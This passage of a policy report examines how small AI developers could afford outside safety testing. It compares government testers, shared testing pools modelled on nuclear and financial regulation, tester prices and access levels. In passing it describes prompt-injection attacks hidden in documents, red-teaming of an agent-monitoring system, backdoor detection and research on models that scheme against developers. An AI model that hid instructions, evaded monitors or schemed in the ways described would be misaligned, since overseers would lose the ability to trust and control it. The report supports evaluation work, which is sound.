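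The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but some were lawyers and policy officials rather than technical experts. The Office can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help. It can therefore combine public authority with private testers, as Stein and colleagues suggest.

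None of the three is publicly known to have tested a product like the records summariser. DeepSeek has fewer employees than the largest American laboratories, but it trains models that compete with theirs. A nuclear start-up can apply for laboratory time every quarter, but an AI start-up that wanted a government test would mostly have to hope that an institute took an interest in its model.

### Queues, hiring and politics

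If the law required government tests before release, a queue would delay sales. A large company can live on the income from its existing products while it waits, but a start-up with one product may run out of money. Supporters could reply that government should test only for the gravest risks, and that a deadline could let a developer go ahead if the testers hadn't finished. But if the testers had too few staff to meet the deadline, the models they hadn't reached would go on sale unexamined.

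Hiring is therefore central to the proposal, but governments find it hard to match what AI companies pay. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited specialists from universities and private firms whom a public body could appoint at short notice. This would help with sudden surges in demand for testing, though specialists would need clearances in advance for the most sensitive work. It would also bring back private testers, but government rather than the developer would choose them.

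Government agencies can also lose staff quickly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected to have about 121 fewer full-time posts for direct work in 2026, a fall of 7 percent, mainly because of a federal resignation scheme and other voluntary departures. Its standard rate rose from $318 to $337 because overheads were spread over fewer working hours. A small developer that relied on a shrinking agency for testing could both wait longer and pay more.

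Changes of government also affect what public testers look for. In 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Trump administration renamed the American institute and gave it more responsibility for assessing foreign competitors' models. Even the NRC, which Congress set up as an independent commission, adopted its new fee caps to carry out a presidential order. A hospital worried about bias in the records summariser couldn't count on a public body to keep testing for it.

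Supporters can answer that private testers also face pressure, from clients who might not hire them again. A legislature could also protect public testers by defining their duties in law, giving their directors fixed terms and requiring test results to be published. These measures would make interference more visible, but the government would still control the testers' budget.

Government testers could also overlook small developers. An institute that can test only a few dozen models a year will start with the most capable ones, which come mostly from large or well-funded companies. If small developers pose less risk, this is a good use of scarce testers, but the records company would still have to find and pay for its own test. To change that, a government would have to set aside money or testers' time for small companies. The nuclear vouchers, with their five bonus points, do not do this.

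## The case for sharing testers among developers

Small developers that can't afford a tester, and can't count on a government one, could join a testing pool, in which several developers jointly fund or use the same testers, tests or facilities. A pool could be an industry body whose reviewers visit every member, a common red team that attacks each member's system in turn, or a joint test of a supplier that several companies depend on. Members would split the bill and could learn from flaws found at other companies before attackers used them. US nuclear operators have had an industry body since 1979 and a common team of mock attackers since 2004, and EU law lets financial firms test a shared supplier together.

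### Peer review among nuclear operators

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, recognising that trouble at one nuclear plant affects every company that runs one. According to INPO's own account in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, its 22 members include every company licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States.

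INPO visits each plant about every two years, alternating full peer reviews with smaller visits. Full reviews have historically used teams of 18 to 25 experts. For the smaller visits, INPO sends more people to plants that are doing badly. The reviewers watch operators handle simulated emergencies and compare the plant with standards that INPO writes with its members. These standards often require more than the law does. The NRC's inspectors check legal compliance separately.

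Many of the reviewers come from other plants. About a third of INPO's technical staff are on loan or liaison from other organisations, and loans usually last 18 to 24 months. INPO expected about 650 more people to join it for short assignments in 2025. Reviewers from other plants bring recent experience and return home knowing how others solve the same problems.

After each of the smaller visits, the team gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and briefs the utility's chief executive. Members may not share INPO's reports with outsiders or use them to gain a competitive advantage. INPO says plant staff would be less frank without this confidentiality. However, members let INPO send its reports to their collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and the results affect members' premiums. If a utility ignores a serious problem, INPO can take the matter to its chief executive,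 then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists numerical grades, industry pressure and insurance rates among the reasons the system works.

INPO attributes large improvements over 45 years to the industry's commitment, supported by INPO's own work. Unplanned and extended shutdowns have become much rarer, safety systems are more reliable, and fewer plants receive low ratings. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to INPO, because every US operator is a member, which leaves no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. Emergency reactor shutdowns also increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and INPO says that its goal of halving serious equipment and operating failures from their 2021 level is proving difficult.

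Peer review can also miss a serious fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin liner. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had prevented it. INPO started special reviews for this type of leak in 2003.

INPO supplements government regulation. If it learns that a member has broken federal rules, it must make sure that someone tells the NRC. Claims Journal (2010) reported that Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the White House commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, said the commission might recommend a similar body for offshore drilling, but only in addition to strong federal regulation.

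Small AI developers would struggle to afford such a body. INPO's budget is about $110 million. That averages $5 million per member, more than twice the records company's entire payroll. Confidential scores would also do little to help the company when a hospital asked for evidence that its product was safe. A pool could publish only a pass or fail result, but its members' staff might then be less frank with reviewers.

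### One team to attack every plant

The NRC tests the guards at nuclear plants by staging mock attacks at least once every three years. A team with blank-firing weapons and laser equipment tries to reach and "destroy" the systems that keep the reactor safe. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the mock attackers were guards from the same plant, guards from other plants or police officers. In trial exercises afterwards, they did not always fight like credible, well-trained attackers.

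According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), the NRC decided in December 2003 that the industry should supply a trained team. The agency would have needed to hire 40 people to create its own, and its staff thought this would take too long. They also liked the idea that guards could spend two or three years as attackers, then return to their plants and train their colleagues. Industry executives had been reluctant to create a single team because they feared it would become more skilled than the attackers the law required plants to repel.

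The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, received two bids and in June 2004 hired Wackenhut, a security company that already guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. The choice surprised the NRC's managers, one of whom wondered whether Wackenhut would attack its competitors' sites harder than its own. POGO, a watchdog group, called it a "blatant conflict of interest". NRC staff replied that Wackenhut's knowledge of nuclear plants should make its team a better adversary. Both arguments had merit, since the few companies with the right experience had mostly gained it by working for the industry.

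At the NRC's request, NEI made three commitments. The manager of the attack team would now report to Wackenhut's chief executive instead of the head of its nuclear guard business. The team would recruit from all plants, including those guarded by competitors. No team member would attack the plant where they normally worked.

The inspector general found these steps reasonable but said they could not guarantee complete separation between attackers and guards. The steps were voluntary, and the NRC had no power to enforce them. The NRC had also sent out the schedule of exercises earlier than necessary, and an employee on loan to NEI may have leaked the date of one. In March 2006 the manager who was supposed to keep the attackers separate took another job inside Wackenhut.

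The NRC's control of the exercises was a stronger safeguard. Its inspectors chose the targets, approved the attack plans and decided the result, and its contractors followed the attackers around the site. The inspector general's staff watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign of cheating, although three exercises would not reveal an occasional leak. Federal law now requires the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest in these exercises. In a 2024 letter, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Oversight of Mock Adversary Force*, the NRC told NEI that it would bill the association for the time an inspector spent watching the team train.

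The arrangement split in 2018, when two large operators, Entergy and NextEra, left NEI. When they could not agree on terms to keep using the team, they formed their own. They first proposed that Entergy guards attack Entergy plants and NextEra guards attack NextEra plants, so a successful attack would have harmed the attackers' own employer. The NRC increased its supervision and billed the two companies an extra $455,296 for 2018.

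The split led the agency's staff to compare long-term alternatives in the NRC's *Options for a Long-Term Alternative* (2019). A team from the West Virginia National Guard would have had no ties to the industry and seemed the cheapest option, based on limited cost figures. The staff still recommended industry-run teams, partly because these already worked and partly because their members took useful skills back to their plants. Some staff members disagreed and preferred the National Guard, pointing out that no rule required operators to keep supplying a team.

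The commissioners accepted the recommendation, and two industry teams still do the work. In a 2026 background paper, the NRC reports that the exercises continue to reveal weaknesses that don't show up in written security plans. But in 2025 NEI asked the agency to let plant owners lead the exercises instead. NRC staff have proposed giving owners a larger part in writing the attack scenarios, which would weaken one of the main protections against conflicts of interest.

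An AI red team shared by many developers could have a similar conflict if its supplier also sold them filters or monitoring software. The team might go easy on systems that use its supplier's products, or be especially hard on systems that use a competitor's. An outside authority could reduce this risk by choosing what to attack and judging the results, as the NRC does. Small developers would also need some protection against the shared team splitting up, because they couldn't build a replacement as Entergy and NextEra did.

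### Testing a shared supplier

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires some financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, usually every three years. Testers study which hackers are likely to target the firm, then imitate them in an attack on the live computer systems behind its most important services.

Most small firms do not have this duty. DORA exempts microenterprises, which generally have fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. It also exempts several types of firm that follow simplified rules, including small pension institutions and small investment firms with few links to the rest of the financial system. Supervisors choose which of the remaining firms must take the test, based mainly on how much damage a failure would do and how exposed the firm's technology is.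 A payment company with fifteen employees is too large to be a microenterprise, but a supervisor would be unlikely to choose it.

Pooled testing is for suppliers that serve many firms. If twenty banks use the same cloud company, twenty separate simulated attacks on its live systems could disrupt its other customers or expose their data. Where testing poses such a risk to customers outside the financial sector, the banks and the supplier can agree in writing to hold one test. The supplier hires an outside tester, and one designated bank directs the work. The test must cover the supplier's services that support the participating banks' critical functions. It then counts as a threat-led test by each of them, although each bank remains responsible for its own compliance.

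It is unclear how often firms have used pooled testing under DORA. The law is still new, firms take the test only every three years, and participants have good reason to keep the results secret. So far, DORA shows that legislators can write pooled testing into law, but it provides less evidence that pooled testing works.

The idea could suit small AI developers, because many of them build on the same few models. Suppose twenty start-ups use one company's closed model. Under a similar rule, that company could hire a red team, one start-up could direct the team on behalf of the rest, and all twenty could rely on the findings. The start-ups would not each need permission to attack the model. As a group of customers, they might also have enough influence to get its flaws fixed.

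Such a test would cover only what the start-ups have in common. A records summariser could still leak data because of how its engineers connected the model to patients' files. A law based on DORA would therefore need to let the shared test replace only part of each company's own test.

### What AI companies already share

AI's closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Only companies that develop frontier models can join, so the records company would not be eligible. Members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, and the Forum publishes reports on how they manage risk. Unlike INPO, it does not send reviewers to score each member.

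The Frontier Model Forum says that its members, which are large AI companies, often differ in what they want from outside tests and how they carry them out. A pool of small developers would first have to agree on what it wanted from outside testers, and would then compete with these companies for the same few testers.

In one of its recitals, the EU's Code of Practice encourages sharing by recognising that companies can work more efficiently when they share evaluation methods or infrastructure. A small developer could cite the recital when asking a larger one for help, but the larger one could refuse because a recital creates no duty to share.

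### Taking part without control

Small members of a pool might have no say in its decisions. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied this problem in government and academic evaluations, covering twelve projects concerned with Africa and three joint tests that an international network of government AI institutes ran in 2024 and 2025. They used public documents to record who decided what to test and how to score it, and who controlled the computing power, data, money and access to models.

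Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in two of the joint tests. In the February 2025 test, its staff checked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In July 2025 they had more say over the content and wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but they did not control the evaluation. Singapore's institute ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring instructions. There is no record of Kenya running a model itself or having a right to repeat the test later.

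In the July test, the automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the scoring model. For most types of risk, disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best placed to notice errors in Kiswahili had little control over the scoring. This affected Kenya's status and would have made the errors harder to correct, though the records don't show that it caused them.

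The African projects followed a similar pattern. Where African researchers designed an evaluation but relied on others for computing power or access to models, Adan and colleagues rated their independence as partial at best. Only two projects earned a high rating, but they show that a narrow evaluation can be both cheap and independent. The Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI tested speech recognition, using a grant to pay for about 20 hours of computing on powerful chips. South African universities built a collection of tweets for testing how well models recognise sentiment in five African languages, using their own computers and some paid cloud services, with no dedicated funding.

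Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends partly on their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test. Public reports may also leave out some of what participants did, and they don't show whether a participant wanted a larger role. A shortage of money doesn't fully explain the pattern, because Canada is a rich country and also has no recorded model runs in the joint tests. It may have chosen to specialise in other work.

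The study recommends that each participant in a joint test get direct access to the model, lead at least one part of the work and be free to publish separately. A pool of AI developers could adopt some of these rules. For example, the records company might lead the design of tests for medical software and keep the files so it could repeat the tests after an update.

The institutes in these joint tests, however, were evaluating other people's models, while a developer in a pool would be helping to evaluate its own. If the records company could choose the scoring rules for its own product, its test would be less independent. A pool should let members suggest risks to test for and correct factual errors, but leave the final choice of methods and the verdict to staff who don't work for any member.

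### Obstacles for small AI developers

Members of a pool would have to trust it with their secrets. Nuclear operators compete in some areas, but many sell electricity in different regions, so they lose little when a visitor from another utility sees how they maintain a pump. Two start-ups selling records summarisers may be bidding for the same hospital, and a reviewer on loan from one could learn the other's prompts, customers and unreleased features. The pool could avoid this by employing its own testers and sharing only general lessons, such as how an attacker can hide instructions in a scanned letter. It would also need to give the affected company time to fix the flaw before telling its competitors.

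Using its own testers would sacrifice some of the training that nuclear companies get by lending staff. But a small AI developer could hardly spare anyone for long. If the records company sent one of its fifteen employees away for 18 months, it would lose about 7 percent of its workforce for that time. A week attacking an unrelated product might teach an engineer some of the same skills, with less risk to competitors' secrets.

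Antitrust law limits what pool members can agree on. US law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU competition law has a similar rule. A pool that develops tests or shares attack methods should be fairly safe. Using its meetings to discuss prices or agree on release dates would be much riskier. A pool of small developers has an advantage because its tiny market share gives it little power to harm competition. The risk grows when large companies join or when customers start to insist on the pool's approval.

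A 1961 US Supreme Court case shows how testing can become an antitrust problem. Radiant Burners, which made a ceramic gas burner, sued the American Gas Association and several of its members. It alleged that the association's laboratory had twice refused to approve the burner, using tests that were not objective and were influenced by Radiant's competitors. It also alleged that gas companies would not supply customers who used unapproved burners. The Court did not decide whether the allegations were true, but it ruled that the claims could go ahead under antitrust law. An AI testing pool would face less antitrust risk if it published its criteria, admitted any developer that met them and let companies appeal bad results.

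Free riding would make a pool hard to fund. If twenty start-ups paid for a set of tests and published it, a twenty-first could use it for nothing. Some of the twenty might then stop paying, and the rest would have to pay more or let the tests go out of date. Members could keep the newest tests to themselves, but other companies would then go on selling products with flaws that those tests could find.

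INPO has largely avoided this problem because every operator is a member and its ratings affect their insurance. It also only has to track 22 companies, none of which can start running a reactor without being noticed. AI start-ups open and close often, and most have no equivalent of the operators' collective insurer. Insurers or hospitals could give them a reason to join by asking for proof of membership, and a law could require them to contribute. Without such pressure, the companies that joined would probably be those that already cared most about testing.

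Large companies could solve the funding problem by paying most of the costs, but they might then expect to choose the tests. A frontier developer would probably want to spend the money on testing for biological weapons and advanced hacking risks, while the records company needs someone to attack its handling of referral letters. Large members could also support standards that only a company with a permanent safety team could meet, perhaps because they have such teams themselves. Giving every member one vote would protect small developers, but the large ones might then leave and stop contributing. One possible compromise is to reserve a fixed share of the budget for small members' tests.

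Sharing would also be harder because AI products differ so much. The NRC defines the attackers that every nuclear plant must be able to repel, so one team can prepare for all the plants. AI developers have no such definition. A test for an image generator is of little use to a company whose product summarises text, and even two text products may have different users, data and safeguards.

The records company would gain most from a pool of companies that make similar medical software, because they could split the cost of realistic files about invented patients and of a clinician to judge the answers. But these companies would also be its closest competitors, with the most to gain from learning its secrets and the most reason to worry about antitrust law. Sharing the test files and the clinician would be safer than sharing the full results of attacks on each other's products, because it would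 reveal little about those products.

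## What testing costs and whether testers can be found

How much companies save by sharing testers depends on how much of the testing cost they can share. A red-team test has a fixed cost, F, for working out the threats, writing the tests and setting up a secure place to run them. It also has a cost, v, that recurs with every model, because testers have to rerun the attacks, pay for computing and judge the answers. The developer's own staff also spend time on the test.

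Private testers rarely publish prices. Governments publish what they pay, but most of their contracts concern frontier models and severe risks, which cost more to test than a product that summarises patients' records.

### What governments have paid

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) buys much of its testing work from outside suppliers, and several of its contracts are mostly fixed cost. DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024), a notice from the Institute's parent department, values a contract with the firm Faculty at £298,000 to £900,000. Under it, Faculty spent four and a half months helping to work out how attackers might get around a model's safeguards. PublicTechnology reports a deal of nearly £500,000 with Pattern Labs to model new attacks and the defences against them. AISI (2026) published a six-month contract worth £348,959 for work on the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure.

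Writing the tests can cost more than identifying the threats. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) offered £950,000 for a year's work on chemistry and biology tests. According to an AISI award notice for the same amount, the supplier writes questions and marking schemes, has human experts answer the questions so that AISI can compare their scores with the model's, and has experts mark the answers.

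Laboratory studies are expensive because people have to do the work by hand. DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024) announced a trial to find out whether language models help non-experts do practical biology. DSIT paid Imperial College Projects £210,281 to design and run this one short study, which covered one kind of risk. By contrast, when DSIT sought an outside review of the Institute's risk assessment methods, which involves no attack on a model, every bid was about £64,000.

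The EU AI Office split its €9.08 million tender for outside technical help into six lots (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). The lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a budget of about €1.8 million. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) lists six organisations that will share this work over three years, so the budget averages about €100,000 per organisation per year. The tender notice (European Commission, *Artificial Intelligence Act*) asks for threat models, new tests, and red-teaming and laboratory studies on demand, so the price covers both F and v.

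Tests of hacking ability can require expensive information about software flaws. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a request to the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. Ten of these flaws would therefore cost $500,000 to $1 million, before the cost of writing the test. The test would also lose value as software makers fixed the flaws.

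### Computing and testers' time

Computing costs depend on how long the model works on each task. Suppose an AI service charges €3 per million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads or writes. Sending the records summariser 5,000 attacks of 10,000 tokens each would cost €150. An agent, a model that carries out long tasks using software tools, might use 20 million tokens on one attempt. Testing it on 200 tasks, with ten attempts at each, would cost €120,000.

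Evaluators of frontier models face large bills. Epoch AI lists a grant of $600,000 in July 2026 for its computing budget alone. More complex systems also tend to need more test runs. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation to the result. Repeating the test can average out some of that variation, but each repeat adds to the cost.

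Skilled testers are expensive too. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI, has advertised for researchers at $250,000 to $500,000 a year. Assuming 220 working days a year, two people at that salary would together earn $45,000 to $91,000 during the Code of Practice's 20 business days. Doubling this to cover taxes, offices and management gives $91,000 to $182,000.

That estimate may be too high for the records company, because its testers would not need to be frontier researchers. But a team of two people working for a month is realistic. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI systems, describes a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

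### A bill for fifteen people

Suppose a test for the records company has a fixed cost of €300,000 and a recurring cost of €100,000. At $1.15 to the euro, the estimate for two testers is €79,000 to €158,000, so the recurring cost is plausible. The fixed cost is harder to judge. Most of the British contracts for threat models and tests were worth more, but they dealt with harder problems than a summariser that might leak patients' data.

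A company that commissions the test alone pays €400,000, made up of a fixed cost F of €300,000 and a separate cost v of €100,000. If n companies share the fixed cost equally, each pays F/n + v. With ten companies, each pays €130,000. This reduces the cost from 20 percent to 7 percent of the company's $2.25 million payroll (about €1.96 million).

Sharing saves much less of the developer's own staff time. Suppose two engineers spend ten days each preparing the system and realistic files, one is on call for the 20-day test, and two spend ten days each reviewing the results. That makes 60 working days, worth about €36,000, not counting repairs. A pool could supply the files, but the developer's engineers would still have to connect their product and check the findings.

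The €130,000 figure holds only if all ten companies can use exactly the same threat model and tests. If only a share r of the fixed work is reusable, each company pays v, plus rF/n for the shared part and (1 − r)F for work specific to its product. The table shows the cost per company in thousands of euros, excluding staff time.

| Companies sharing | All fixed work reusable | Half reusable | One-fifth reusable |
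|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 250 | 325 | 370 |
| 5 | 160 | 280 | 352 |
| 10 | 130 | 265 | 346 |
| 20 | 115 | 258 | 343 |

The similarity of the products matters more than the size of the pool. If two companies can reuse all of each other's testing, each pays less than it would in a pool of twenty that can reuse only half. Each new member also saves the others less than the one before, because no company's bill can fall below v, the cost of the testing it can't share.

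Tests can also be reused only for a limited time. In *Series A*, an announcement by the evaluation company Vals AI, Krishnan (2026) writes that models master old benchmarks within months and that tests leak into new models' training data. Vals AI has a commercial interest in selling new tests, but Axios also reports that routine hacking tests have become too easy for many frontier models. A pool that had to replace its tests every year would pay F every year. While the tests last, though, even a company working alone can spread their cost over its own releases. With four releases in a year, it would pay F + 4v, or €700,000, which is €175,000 per release.

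At British contract prices, rather than the assumed ones, a small company could hardly afford to test for biological risks on its own. At €1.15 to the pound, the £950,000 for chemistry and biology tests is about €1.09 million, and the laboratory trial is about €242,000. If the first figure were the shared cost F and the second the per-developer cost v, a lone developer would pay €1.33 million, or 68 percent of the records company's payroll. Ten developers would each pay €351,000, still 18 percent. The split between F and v is rough, because part of the trial's price went on designing it, and the Institute already had a set of tests to build on. Developers could also share a laboratory trial if they built on the same model.

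A government could remove most of F by writing the tests and letting developers use them. The European Commission is paying for tests that it will keep private, which stops them from leaking but also stops small developers from reusing them. *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, Scale AI's announcement of its partnership with the US government's testing institute, describes a middle course in which developers "of all sizes" could test a model once and share the results with several governments. Scale AI, which sells testing, gave no prices.

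### What small defence contractors pay

The US Department of Defense imposes a comparable duty on contractors that handle sensitive military information. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) scheme checks whether they meet 110 security requirements. Depending on the contract, a company either assesses itself or hires an accredited assessor. In its October 2024 rule, the department published detailed estimates of what each option costs over three years.

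| | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | $37,000 | $49,000 |
| Outside certification | $105,000 | $118,000 |

A small company would pay almost 90 percent as much as a larger one for outside certification. Using an outside certifier adds about $67,000 to the small company's costs over the three years. That would be 1 percent of the records company's payroll each year, far less than even the shared red-team test would cost.

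CMMC is cheaper mainly because contractors pay almost none of F. The National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote the requirements and the procedures for checking them, and tens of thousands of contractors can use the same ones. The assessor also audits compliance rather than red-teaming. A standard test of this kind for AI developers might cost about as much as CMMC, but it would be worse than red-teaming at finding failures nobody had thought to list.

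The estimates leave out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because contractors already had to meet them under earlier contract terms. A contractor with poor security could spend much more on repairs than on the assessment. Similarly, an AI developer whose model failed a red-team test could spend much more on fixing the model than on the test, so a legislator who counted only testers' fees would underestimate the rule's cost.

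### Who is there to hire

The best-known evaluators have grown quickly but are still small. CNBC (2026) reported in October that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff. It had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR is funded mainly by donations and refuses payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models.

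Donations could let METR test small developers' models for free, but it has chosen other work. Its evaluations and reviews of particular companies in 2026 are almost all of OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it examined the most capable internal models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. If METR is right about which models are most dangerous, this is a sensible use of a small staff. Even if 24 of its people worked in pairs and did only 20-day tests, they could complete only about 130 a year.

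Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, also prioritizes frontier companies. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a public mission. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its evaluations was growing faster than it could meet as a nonprofit, and that it would keep working with frontier companies. It planned to offer its new monitoring products first to companies at the frontier of AI agents and later to a broader market. By May, according to *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026), evaluations had become the second priority of its scheming research, behind understanding how future models might come to scheme. It had three people in a new San Francisco office and hoped to have more than ten by the end of the year.

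Transluce has sought $11 million for a year's work and earned about a fifth of its funding from customers. It planned to spend 15 percent of the $11 million, or about $1.65 million, on evaluating new models and urgent public concerns such as child safety. That would pay for about 14 tests at the assumed cost of €100,000 each. Small developers may gain more from its software for analysing what agents do, which more than 25 organisations, including start-ups, had used.

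Vals AI comes closest to a business that an ordinary company could hire. It tests how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. According to CNBC, it grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. The company says its revenue was eight times that of all of 2025 and its customer base had doubled. Anyone can use its product for building custom coding tests. But most of Vals AI's benchmarks measure how well a model does a job, so a hospital could not learn from a good score whether an attacker could extract its patients' records.

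Governments are competing for the same specialists. SecureBio (2026), which assesses biological threats, belongs to the group that won the EU's weapons lot and already had a contract with the US government's testing centre. EquiStamp is a subcontractor on the EU lot. Faculty, which worked on safeguards for the British institute, is now part of the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic is paying for Faculty's staff to work inside Anthropic as evaluators. Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, says the American, British and EU testing bodies all need subcontractors or outside experts for their basic tasks. Moving tests from private firms to government would therefore add few testers at first.

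Some of the public contracts are large enough to occupy specialists for months. AISI (2025) had £2.3 million to buy outside evaluations over about five months. DSIT has also contracted for £5 million of research and evaluation support. In another notice, DSIT (2025) seeks participants for about 20 studies of how much AI helps people with harmful tasks and 20 to 40 studies of its effects on people.

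### Whether large clients crowd out small ones

Large clients probably crowd out small ones in the scarcest specialties. A biosecurity expert can work for a government, a frontier company or a start-up, and the start-up is likely to offer the least money and the least interesting model. Large developers' deadlines make the problem worse. Some testers told Axios they now get days to study a new model instead of weeks. An evaluator on call for such work would struggle to promise a small client a fixed month.

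There is no good count of small developers that have looked for a tester and failed to find one, and most have had no duty to look. The records company needs a different kind of tester from those in greatest demand. Many security firms could learn to test its product by hiding instructions in a referral letter, and a clinician can judge a summary without understanding how models scheme. The shortage of testers may be mild for ordinary product tests.

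Spending by large clients could also increase supply in the long run. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which campaigns for licensed private verifiers, told CNBC that he expects an "influx of capital" into the field. The British government is funding capacity directly through a four-year contract, worth £10.5 million before tax, for a Centre for AI Measurement (Find Tender, *Centre for AI Measurement*). But a law could create demand much faster than new staff can be trained.

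### The queue for medical-device certifiers

The EU's experience with medical devices shows how damaging that mismatch can be. In 2017, partly in response to the scandal over faulty breast implants, the EU adopted a stricter Medical Device Regulation. It required the notified bodies that certify devices to requalify under tougher rules, and it moved many products into classes that need their approval, including much software that makers had been able to certify themselves. This increased demand for certifiers while reducing the number allowed to work under the regulation.

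When the regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, about 20 notified bodies had qualified, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. More than 20,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024.

A 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade group, found that certification took 13 to 18 months on average. Certifiers complained that many manufacturers applied late or sent incomplete files, so the shortage did not cause all of this delay. For a start-up with one product, the wait could cost far more than the fee. A certifier that charged €300 an hour and spent 200 hours on an application would bill €60,000. Over 18 months, the fifteen-person company would pay its staff about €2.9 million,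 perhaps without being able to sell anything.

The regulation gave small makers little protection. It required notified bodies to publish their standard fees and consider small companies' interests when setting them, but it set no discount and reserved no places in the queue. In August 2022 the EU's group of national device regulators urged notified bodies to set aside capacity for small companies and first-time applicants. About half of the companies in MedTech Europe's survey said they were giving the EU lower priority for launching new devices. MedTech Europe was lobbying for changes to the regulation, so this figure may overstate how many did so.

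In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines because it feared shortages of devices. Makers of higher-risk devices that already had certificates got until the end of 2027, and makers of most other devices got until the end of 2028. To qualify, they had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by September 2024. The number of notified bodies rose to about 50 by 2025, some eight years after the regulation was adopted. In December 2025 the Commission proposed further changes to simplify the system.

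The extension helped established companies much more than newcomers. A company with an old certificate could keep selling while it waited, but a start-up with a new device had no certificate to extend. A law that required outside tests of AI models but gave extra time only to models already on the market would favour large developers in the same way.

The records company could itself end up in the medical queue if regulators treat its summariser as a medical device. An AI law could avoid creating a second queue by accrediting testers first, starting the testing requirement only when there were enough of them, and reserving some of their time for small developers. The EU's Code of Practice already limits the wait for newcomers by making an exception for developers that cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

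## What access testers need and small developers can give

A developer that hires a tester must decide how much of the model the tester may see. Testers can usually find more problems with deeper access, but providing it takes engineering time and may expose trade secrets. Some small developers can't offer deep access, because another company holds the model.

### What testers can do with each kind of access

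With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the replies. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also classes as black-box some access that customers don't get, such as a version of the model trained without refusals, or a way to switch off its filters. These help a tester distinguish a model that can't do something from one that declines to. But nobody can try every prompt, so the result depends heavily on the tester's technique. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

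Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token. Suppose a model would reveal a patient's phone number once in 10,000 replies. A tester who collects 1,000 replies has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. With suitable log-probabilities, the tester can calculate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the number. If the number has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.4, the risk is 0.4^10, or about one in 10,000. The tester can do this only for replies they have thought to check.

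Grey-box testers may also fine-tune the model on their own data to see whether a little extra training brings out a dangerous ability. Some can read its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

White-box access lets testers read and change the model's activations. It also gives them gradients, which show how small changes to the input or the model would change the output. Testers can use gradients to calculate which words to alter in an attack instead of guessing. They can also examine the filters separately from the model.

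### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues group these methods into three access levels, which also cover what the developer tells the testers and how much time they get. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusals and the model's written reasoning | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools, topics in the training data, how well the filters work | At least 20 business days |
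| AL2 | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning, responses from the filters | Tool settings, detailed methods of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, full access to the filters | Detailed breakdown of training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

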